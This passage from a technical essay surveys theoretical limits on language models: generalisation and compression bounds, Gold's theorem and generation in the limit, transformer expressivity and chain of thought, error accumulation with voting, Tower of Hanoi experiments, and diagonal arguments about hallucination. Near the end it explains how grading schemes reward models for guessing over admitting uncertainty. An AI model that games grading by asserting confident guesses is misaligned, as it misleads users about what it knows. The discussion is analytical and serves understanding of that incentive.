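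Wilson takes the opposite view, that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation because older theory already covered the case. The proof above divides the permitted risk δ equally among all the functions, but it also works with unequal shares, provided someone fixes them before seeing the data. If the function h gets a share P(h), then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the formula. Equal shares give the original formula, while larger shares for simple functions give a much lower maximum when training finds a simple one.

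One way to measure simplicity is by the size of a compressed file. If C is the number of bits needed to store the function, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most

C ln 2 + 2 ln C

The million-parameter network takes up 4 megabytes uncompressed. It would have to be compressed to about 4.5 kilobytes to bring the added term down to 0.5 with 50,000 examples. That is a lot of compression, but researchers have shown that trained networks can be compressed enough to give useful results. Wilson cites a 2022 proof by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that, with 95 per cent confidence, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on a standard image test. Related results, called PAC-Bayes bounds, apply the same idea to a range of acceptable functions instead of one.

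Compression also explains the experiment with random labels. A network that has learned a real pattern can have a short description, whereas one that has learned 50,000 arbitrary labels has to store them somehow. Wilson shows similar behaviour in much simpler models. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, uses the higher terms only when the data require them, so it fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise perfectly.

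The two papers seem to disagree about PAC-Bayes bounds, which Nagarajan and Kolter found to be nearly vacuous in their examples and Wilson recommends, but they have different aims. A compression bound applies to the function that the compressed file reproduces. In Nagarajan and Kolter's simpler example, the learned weights contain a useful part and a large amount of noise picked up from the training data. Removing the noise leaves a simple classifier with a good guarantee, but that is a different classifier from the one that was trained. Wilson is right that established theory is consistent with large networks that generalise, which is what he wants to show, but Nagarajan and Kolter want an explanation of the network as trained.

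His argument would have been of limited use to a forecaster, though. He traces the formula with unequal shares to 1984 and PAC-Bayes bounds to 1999, but the earliest useful bound for a neural network that he cites is from 2017, when such networks were already a success. A compression bound can be evaluated only after someone has trained the network and measured how small a file it fits into. In 2005 the theory was consistent with large networks generalising but didn't give much reason to expect that they would.

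Wilson says people also over-applied the "no free lunch" theorems. These show that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible data sets, so a method that is good at one problem must be bad at others. Transformers now work well on text, images and much else, although the theorems seemed to mean that each field needed its own specially designed learner. The theorems treat all data sets as equally likely, and nearly all of those are patternless noise. A method can do badly on the noise and still do well on most of the data people collect.

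### Learning a language from examples

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold analysed how a learner could identify a language, defined as a set of strings, from a list of candidates. An adversary shows the learner strings from the correct language one at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every one. After each string the learner names a candidate, and it succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the correct one. Gold proved that for many lists no learner can be sure of success. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes that one such list is the simple languages that finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory, can produce.

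A small example shows why. Suppose that every candidate contains all strings of b's. Candidate 1 also contains the string a, candidate 2 contains a and aa, candidate 3 contains a, aa and aaa, and so on. One last candidate contains every string of a's. The adversary shows the string a, then more and more strings of b's until the learner names candidate 1. The learner must do this eventually, because candidate 1 is correct if a is the only string of a's that ever appears. The adversary then shows aa, waits for the learner to name candidate 2, and continues in the same way. Each string in the last candidate eventually appears, so that candidate is correct, but the learner never settles on it.

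Children seem to do something like what Gold proved impossible, since they learn from mostly correct sentences and adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong. Gold offered three explanations: the possible human languages may be a much narrower set than linguists supposed, children may receive corrections that nobody has recognised, or the order in which they hear sentences may contain information. Many linguists chose the first because it fitted Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born knowing what kinds of grammar are possible. The same reasoning seemed to rule out a machine that learns language from text alone, with no grammar built in.

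Language models then learned to write fluent English from text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, showed how this could be consistent with Gold's theorem. They kept his adversary and list of candidates but changed the learner's goal from identifying the language to producing new strings that belong to it, with no mistakes from some point on. They proved that one learner can do this for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages must be infinite, as *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, or the learner could run out of new strings.

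In the example with a's and b's, the learner can produce longer and longer strings of b's. These are valid in every candidate, so it never needs to identify the correct one.

The general case takes more care because an obvious method can fail. That method is to produce strings from the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples so far. As *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains, if that candidate contains the whole correct language plus some other strings, no example will ever contradict it, and the learner may go on producing invalid strings forever.

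*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this. Their learner builds a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before. Any candidate listed before the correct language that fails to contain it will eventually conflict with an example. After that, the remaining earlier candidates all contain the correct language, so it joins the chain, and every later member of the chain lies inside it. At each step, the learner considers one more candidate from the list, goes as far down the chain as it can, and produces a string from the language it reaches. From some point on, that string is always valid, although the learner never determines which member of the chain is correct.

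A learner that produces only b's makes no mistakes, but it leaves out every string of a's. If it also had to cover the a's, it would have to decide how long they can be, and Gold's adversary could defeat it again. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method gives up breadth in the same way, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that they left open whether every method must. *On the Limits of Language Generation* treats the problem as a trade-off between hallucination, in which a model produces invalid output, and mode collapse, in which it produces only a narrow range of valid output.

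Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem shows that Gold's theorem gave no reason to think machines could not learn to produce valid sentences. Gold had proved that a learner cannot always identify a language, and people had assumed that it must identify a language before it can use one. Gold did not question that assumption in his own list of explanations. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem does not explain why language models work, because nobody trains those models with their algorithm. It also doesn't establish how many examples the learner will need when the list of candidate languages is infinite. For a finite list, *Exploring Facets* reports that the number of examples needed has a bound that depends only on the list.

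### Languages that no human speaks

In a 2023 New York Times essay, Chomsky and two co-authors raised an objection to language models that does not rest on Gold's theorem. They argued that the models learn humanly impossible languages as readily as possible ones, and so can tell us little about how people learn. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that the rules of human grammar depend on how words group into phrases, never on counting words. An impossible language might, for instance, make a sentence negative by putting "not" at the front if the number of words is even and at the end if it is odd. No known language does this.

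Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered English text according to various unnatural rules and trained GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, from scratch on each version. They repeated the training several times for each language to measure the random variation. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, summarise the result as a gradient, in which GPT-2 did worse the more impossible the language was.

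Wang and Ma then ran a smaller experiment, expecting to confirm Chomsky's claim. They trained GPT-2 on ordinary English, English with every sentence reversed, and English with "not" placed according to whether the number of words was even or odd. The table gives its average loss towards the end of training. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better.

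| Training text | Ordinary English | "Not" placed by word count | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple generated sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| About 100 million words of varied text | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. On the larger collection, this number is about 17 for ordinary English and 34 for reversed English. The difference comes from GPT-2, because reversing a sentence destroys no information. A perfect predictor would predict the reversed sentence, taken as a whole, exactly as well as the original.

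The rule that counts words is closer to what linguists mean by an impossible language, and on the larger collection GPT-2 learned it as easily as ordinary English. Wang and Ma trained each model only once, so small differences in their table may be due to chance. They also tested an LSTM, an older, recurrent kind of network that reads text in order and carries a running memory forward, and it showed little difference between the three languages. Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers reported in 2020 that recurrent networks learn unnatural languages as easily as natural ones. Their finding may well be right, but it does not necessarily apply to transformers.

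Critics have replied that these experiments do not test the right thing. Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, points out that GPT-2 learned several of Kallini and colleagues' impossible languages easily, and that the hardest one put the words of each sentence in random order. Random order is hard for any learner because it is unpredictable, so that result shows no special preference for human grammar. Tim Hunter (2025) objected that Kallini and colleagues had not compared their impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. That comparison matters most, because the linguists' theory is about the difference between rules that use phrases and rules that count.

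On present evidence, the claim that language models learn every impossible language as easily as a natural one is false, at least for GPT-2 and reversed English. The narrower claim about counting rules has held up better. Bowers adds that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than a child does, and concludes that they are poor models of human learners. That could be true even if there were no limit on how well a machine can learn English.

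## Theorems about computation and the reach of language models

Theorists have proved that transformers have limits that no amount of training can overcome, just as no amount of training can make a single threshold unit compute exclusive-or. Most of these limits apply to what a transformer can compute when producing a single token, but a language model that writes out its intermediate steps produces many tokens before it answers. Whether a limit applies to an AI system therefore depends on how the system uses the transformer.

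### One pass through a transformer

To produce a token, a transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads give every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, and a small network then transforms the result. A computer can process all the positions in a layer at the same time, which makes transformers quick to train on huge amounts of text. But the layers have to run one after another, and their number doesn't grow with the length of the input. A network with 50 layers performs 50 rounds of computation, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

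Some simple tasks seem to need more rounds than that. One is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. A person can read the string from left to right and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1, which takes one step per bit. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that a transformer cannot compute parity for strings of every length if it uses hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on the one position with the highest score.

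Hahn set a small share of the bits to values that score highly, so that the heads in the first layer attend to those bits and almost none of the others. He then did the same for each later layer. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not depend on the string's length. In a long enough string, some of the remaining bits therefore have no effect on the output. Flipping one of them changes the parity, so the transformer must be wrong about one of the two strings. The same method shows that such a transformer cannot always determine whether the brackets in a string match.

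Real language models use soft attention, which spreads the weight over many positions. Hahn showed that such a transformer becomes less confident about parity as the string grows, because a single bit has less influence on an average. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They also used layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the vectors, to make its answers as confident as they liked. The claim that transformers cannot compute parity is therefore false, although Hahn's theorem about hard attention still holds.

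Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a bound that also covers soft attention. They assumed that the network stores its numbers with about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. This is enough to record a position in the input, but not enough to pack a long input into a single vector. They showed that a circuit of threshold gates can reproduce everything the transformer does in one pass. Each gate tests whether at least (or at most) a given number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a power of n, but the longest path from input to output stays below a fixed length for every n. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

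Parity belongs to TC⁰. One layer of gates can test in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and a few more layers can compute from the results whether the count is even.

Other problems probably lie outside TC⁰, because nobody knows how to solve them without a long series of dependent steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence. But nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), it is still unknown whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

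Merrill and Sabharwal also pointed out that their result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve small cases of a hard problem. They added that it doesn't cover a transformer that reads its own earlier output, as a language model does whenever it writes more than one token.

### What writing out the steps adds

A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer and can then use as input. To find the parity of a string of bits, for example, a model can write "even" or "odd" for each bit in turn, and the last word is the answer. Each word depends only on the previous word and one more bit, so a single pass can easily compute it.

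*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) turned this idea into a general theorem about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens, each of which records one step.

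The transformer has no tape, but Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it can do without one. The transformer adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then.

The table shows how the reach of transformers depends on the number of intermediate tokens.

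| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Whatever a finite automaton, or a Turing machine that takes about n steps, can compute, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results in the table assume hard attention that averages over ties, and a slightly generalised normalisation. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Minsky and Papert had the same doubt about networks with many layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is likely to be intractable in practice.

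A chain of thought does not remove every limit, as Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, have proved. Write CoT(r(n)) for the class of problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) intermediate tokens. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any positive ε, however small,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

where ⊊ means that the first class is contained in the second and is smaller. So with n^1.01 tokens, transformers can solve some problem that no transformer can solve with n.

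The proof starts from the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It states that with sufficiently more time, Turing machines can solve problems that no Turing machine can solve in the shorter time. For example, they can solve problems in t⁹ steps that they cannot solve in t³. A Turing machine needs at most about t³ steps to imitate a transformer that writes t tokens, and a transformer can imitate t⁹ steps of a Turing machine by writing t⁹ tokens. Transformers that write t⁹ tokens can therefore solve problems that transformers limited to t tokens cannot.

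Le and colleagues narrowed the gap from t⁹ to barely more than t with a technique called padding. They assumed, for contradiction, that raising the number of tokens from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε) never helps. Adding meaningless filler to the input makes a larger number of tokens count as a small one relative to the longer input, so the assumption applies to the larger number too. Repeating this argument extends the assumption to higher and higher powers, until it contradicts the result about t⁹.

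This result depends on no unproved conjecture, unlike the examples of problems that one pass cannot solve. For any fixed number of tokens, there are problems a model cannot solve, but a longer chain of thought lets it solve more of them. These problems are impossible only because they exceed a resource limit, as is detecting a graviton with a detector the size of Jupiter.

### An argument that agents must fail

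Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, inferred a much broader prohibition from the time-hierarchy theorem. They wrote about agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes.

Attention compares each of the N input tokens with every other one, and each token is a vector of d numbers, so the work grows as N²·d. The model does this much work however hard the question is. In Sikka and Sikka's test, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, performed 109,243,372,873 operations for every 17-token prompt. Since the time-hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need more time than others, they concluded that no model can correctly carry out a task that needs more than about N²·d operations. In their Theorem 1, they state that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³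 or higher, where n is less than N, then a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They added that agents cannot reliably check one another's work on such tasks either.

Nobody disputes the time-hierarchy theorem, but Sikka and Sikka needed three further inferences to reach their conclusion, and all three are wrong.

They treated the computation for one token as the computation for the whole answer. One of their examples is listing all 2ᵏ strings of k symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. A model that writes this list performs at least 2ᵏ passes, one for each token, so its total computation grows at least as fast as the list. The model may well run out of space before it finishes, but N²·d doesn't measure that limit.

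They also treated a statement about growth as a limit at a particular size. A quantity that grows as n³ eventually overtakes one that grows as n², but it may be far smaller at any size that matters. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the ordinary method takes about 2 million operations, and the 17-token pass used more than 50,000 times as many. Llama therefore wouldn't fail to multiply the matrices for lack of operations. It could still fail because it performs the same fixed operations for every prompt and cannot use them for whatever the task requires.

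Sikka and Sikka's comparison of growth rates gives the opposite result for matrix multiplication. A prompt containing two n × n matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is greater than n³ for every n. By their measure, the model has enough computation to multiply the matrices at every size.

The theorems about TC⁰ show that a single pass of a language model is limited by the number of operations that must happen in sequence, not by the total number. Matrix multiplication takes many operations, but it is in TC⁰ because all the entries of the product can be computed at the same time. Following a finite automaton through n symbols takes only n operations, but each depends on the one before, and a single pass probably cannot do this for every automaton.

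The last mistake was to assume that a task requires as much computation as one method of doing it. Sikka and Sikka use the example of the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They say that verifying that a route through n cities is the shortest, without heuristics or approximations, requires comparing it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes. For 20 cities this is about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes.

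Dynamic programming finds the exact answer with far less work. For each set of cities the traveller might have visited, and each city where he might have ended up, it keeps only the shortest path, because a longer one cannot be part of the best route. This takes about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 4 × 10⁸, which is less than a two-hundredth of the operations in the 17-token pass. To prove that a task needs a certain amount of work, a theorist has to rule out every faster method. The time-hierarchy theorem proves that hard problems exist, but it does not show that this problem or matrix multiplication is one of them.

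The same example undermines their claim that verifying a task is often harder than doing it. Anyone who can find the shortest route can check a proposed route by finding the shortest one and comparing the lengths.

Sikka and Sikka also define hallucination so broadly that their theorem would be hard to test. When a model gives the right answer to a task above their limit, they say it must have done so by accident and count the answer as a hallucination too.

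#### Their reply on reasoning models

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, write a long chain of thought before they answer. Sikka and Sikka do not believe this overcomes the limit, though they call this belief an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later.

One of their two reasons is that each token of the reasoning still involves only the usual amount of computation, while the step that token has to carry out may need more. But Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a transformer can divide any Turing machine's computation into steps small enough for a single pass. A trained model may fail to find such a division, but the N²·d limit doesn't prevent it from finding one.

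The other reason is that many tasks need far more reasoning tokens than models have, such as tasks with an enormous number of unavoidable steps. For example, neither a language model nor any other computer will list all of the about 10¹⁸ strings of 60 bits.

Sikka and Sikka concede that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". That gives up most of their case against agents, because an agent typically calls a model many times and puts the results of earlier calls into the next prompt. It makes no difference to the computation whether these calls go to several models or several copies of one. Sikka and Sikka also mention systems that combine a model with other software. An agent can write a short program for the travelling salesperson problem, run it and report the result, so the network doesn't have to do the search itself.

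They are right that the amount of computation behind a single token does not increase when the question is harder. Someone who demands an immediate answer to a problem with many dependent steps should expect a guess. Le and colleagues have also proved a correct version of what Sikka and Sikka wanted from the time-hierarchy theorem, which is that any fixed allowance of tokens leaves some problems unsolved. And their advice to be very careful with language models where accuracy matters is sensible even without their theorem. (Other theorists have argued that a language model must sometimes be wrong for reasons that would apply to any computer.)

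### How errors accumulate

There is a simpler argument that agents will fail at long tasks. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, so a model that gets 99% of its steps right would almost never complete a thousand-step task.

The calculation assumes that nobody catches a mistake before it does damage. Suppose instead that a system makes three independent tries at every step and accepts the majority answer. A step now fails only if at least two tries go wrong, which has a probability of

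3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.0003

Tripling the work raises the chance of completing all 1,000 steps to about 0.74, which is about 17,000 times the original chance.

This depends on the tries being independent, so that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely. Copies of the same model that read the same prompt may well make the same mistake. If a tenth of the errors are shared, so that all the tries fail together on about one step in a thousand, the chance of completing the task is only about 0.29. More votes cannot raise it above about 0.37, because they cannot correct shared errors.

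An agent can also catch mistakes without voting. Like a programmer, it can run its code and repair it after a crash. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ applies only to tasks in which every error is final. It also assumes that e stays constant, but a model may make more mistakes as its own earlier output fills the prompt.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers have used the Tower of Hanoi to test how well language models carry out long sequences of steps. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

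In a widely discussed paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models this puzzle and three others. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at eight disks, which takes 255.

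Two of their other findings were more surprising. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty of their token budget left. And when Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. The researchers took their results to suggest a fundamental limit on how far the reasoning of current models can scale, and Sikka and Sikka cited the paper in support of their own argument.

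A constant error rate would produce part of this pattern. A model that gets 1% of its moves wrong would solve five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves however many disks there are, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and failed before the fiftieth with twelve. It also did much worse on River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain rules. With three pairs the solution has 11 moves, but Claude went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few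 larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few examples.

Critics soon found faults in the tests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the results reflect limits on output length and unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also notes that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, for example, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people.

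Both faults are real, but they account for only some of the failures. Claude was already failing River Crossing with three pairs, which is solvable. If each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, the solution for eight disks takes some 2,500 tokens, and the solution would not exceed the limit of 64,000 until there were 13 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a later Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, and concludes that a lack of tokens was not the main problem.

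The *Comment* is nevertheless right that the results don't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues tested a handful of models and asked each to write out the entire solution in one attempt.

#### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, changed the procedure by making a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, for every move. Each prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. With 20 disks, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

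They used voting to correct errors. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer is correct with probability p, the required lead is k votes and the task has s steps, the chance of completing it is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

on the pessimistic assumption that all the wrong answers agree with each other. For 20 disks and a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of success, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long needs only a few more votes per step. The model's actual error rate was closer to one in a thousand, and so a lead of three was enough.

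Meyerson and colleagues also checked whether the errors were independent. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, mainly when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. The model's error rate rose to about 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens. The system therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked again. This removed some shared errors, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

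The result refutes the claim that a process built from language-model calls must break down after a few hundred steps. It also contradicts Sikka and Sikka's claim about agents, unless they count a million separate calls as several models working together. If they do, their limit excludes very little.

Shojaee and colleagues' observations of a model writing the whole solution in one attempt remain valid, but the limit they inferred does not apply to a system that makes one call per move and takes votes. Meyerson and colleagues provided the strategy and divided the task into steps themselves, so they did not show that a model can plan a long task. They also chose a puzzle in which every step has one correct answer, so a program can compare answers exactly. Exact comparison could fail for a step in a business plan, because two good answers might not share a sentence.

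None of these experiments contradicts a theorem. Hahn's result and the TC⁰ bound apply to a single pass, but Meyerson and colleagues used at least three passes for every move. Le and colleagues' theorem implies that some problems need more tokens than a given budget allows, but not that the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks is one of them. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ is still correct for a process without error correction.

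### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on more varied tasks, many of them in software. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

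Growth like this is compatible with errors accumulating. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. With a horizon of 320 minutes, it would complete 80% of tasks that last about 103 minutes, but would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than five minutes. On the same assumption, the rise from 60 minutes to 320 means fatal mistakes became about five times rarer. A forecaster who put the older model's error rate into the formula would have been wrong about the newer model, because the rate had fallen.

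In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that its current tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

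## Proofs that would bind every computer

Engineers can overcome many of the limits on transformers by letting a model write more tokens or by calling it more often. Some theorists instead start from premises that cover every computer program, so no change of design would help. One way to check such an argument is to ask whether it would also rule out something people do. If it would, either the human brain does something no computer can, or the argument contains a mistake.

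### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They suppose that a function f gives the one correct output, f(s), for every input s, and they define hallucination as returning anything else for even one input. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

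1. List the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Each model appears once for every stage of its training, so more training only moves it to another place on the list.
2. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Choose f(s₀) to be different from what h₀ returns for s₀, f(s₁) to be different from what h₁ returns for s₁, and so on down the list.
4. Every model is now wrong about at least one input, because hᵢ is wrong about sᵢ.

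In the table below the outputs are numbers, and f adds 1 to each number on the diagonal.

| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **7** | 2 | 4 |
| h₁ | 1 | **2** | 9 |
| h₂ | 3 | 2 | **5** |
| f | 8 | 3 | 6 |

A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. Let f(sᵢ) differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, so that f(s₂), for example, cannot be 4, 9 or 5. Then each model hᵢ is wrong about every input from sᵢ onwards.

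Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give their own proof of this stronger result, but it contains a mistake. They choose which model to contradict on input number k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so their f contradicts each model on the list only once. The theorem still holds, because Xu and colleagues' proof is sound.

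The theorem shows that for any such list of models, some possible truth would make all of them wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show that the actual truth is like that. By the same reasoning, a program that always adds correctly is "hallucinating" if we define the correct answer as the sum plus one. A computer can compute Xu and colleagues' f by running the listed models and changing their outputs, though the program that does this is not on the list. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a version in which a single truth makes every possible program wrong somewhere. No computer can compute that truth, because a program that did would never be wrong.

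The theorem also does not establish how often a model errs. Mohsin and colleagues infer from the infinite number of failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still rarely err. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, and so on, halving each time. A model that answers every question of up to 20 words correctly and every longer one wrongly fails on infinitely many inputs, but on only about one in a million of the questions it receives.

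Suzuki and colleagues prove that this is possible in general. With enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. They assume nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so their guarantee might require more data than anyone could collect. The proof therefore shows that the diagonal argument is no reason to expect models to be unreliable, though it gives little reason to expect them to be reliable. They conclude that where hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

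The diagonal argument works for any list of answerers, whether or not they are computers. We could add every human being to the list and construct an f that makes each of them wrong about something, but this would give us no reason to distrust an accountant's figures.

### When a model may say "I don't know"

Mohsin and colleagues give a better example, the halting problem, in which nobody chose the correct answers to contradict a model. The problem is to say whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a program could store the correct answers to those cases in a table, use the model for all the others, and so solve the halting problem.

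But a model can also answer "I don't know". A simple checker could run a program for an hour, then report "halts" if it stopped in that time and "I don't know" otherwise. This checker is never wrong, and a better one could also look for proofs that a program runs for ever. Programmers work under the same limit and still find out whether most of the loops they write will end.

Xu and colleagues' definition obscures the option of admitting ignorance, because it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives some other output. In ordinary use, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, and admitting ignorance is not one. Declining to answer yes or no is sometimes correct. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets. A model asked whether it is true can correctly reply that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove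 it.

A statistical argument explains more about the falsehoods that users encounter. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a minimum rate of hallucination, even under ideal conditions, for models that predict text well and are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the frequencies of what they predict. Suppose such a model has to complete a sentence giving the birthday of someone whose birthday it has never seen. Patterns in other people's birthdays don't help, so the model can do no better than spread its probability over the year, and it will name a wrong date about 364 times in 365. Mohsin and colleagues likewise prove that a model can learn random facts only by seeing enough examples of them.

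*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) extends the analysis to models of any design, including those that reason or search for information. It shows that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year.

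On this account, though, a model that may abstain need not assert falsehoods. Whether abstaining scores better than guessing depends on the grading. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point and "I don't know" still earns zero, the same guess loses 363/365 of a point on average, and a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. Mohsin and colleagues also list the first kind of grading among the causes of hallucination, and note that widely used tests mark admissions of uncertainty as wrong.

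A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless. A useful model has to distinguish questions it can probably answer correctly from those it can't, and current models may do this badly. People also face a tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes, and none of these theorems shows that a machine must handle it worse than a person.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

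The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books of 1989 and 1994, argued that machines face a limit that human mathematicians do not. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), from Against Professional Philosophy, still counts their argument among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer.

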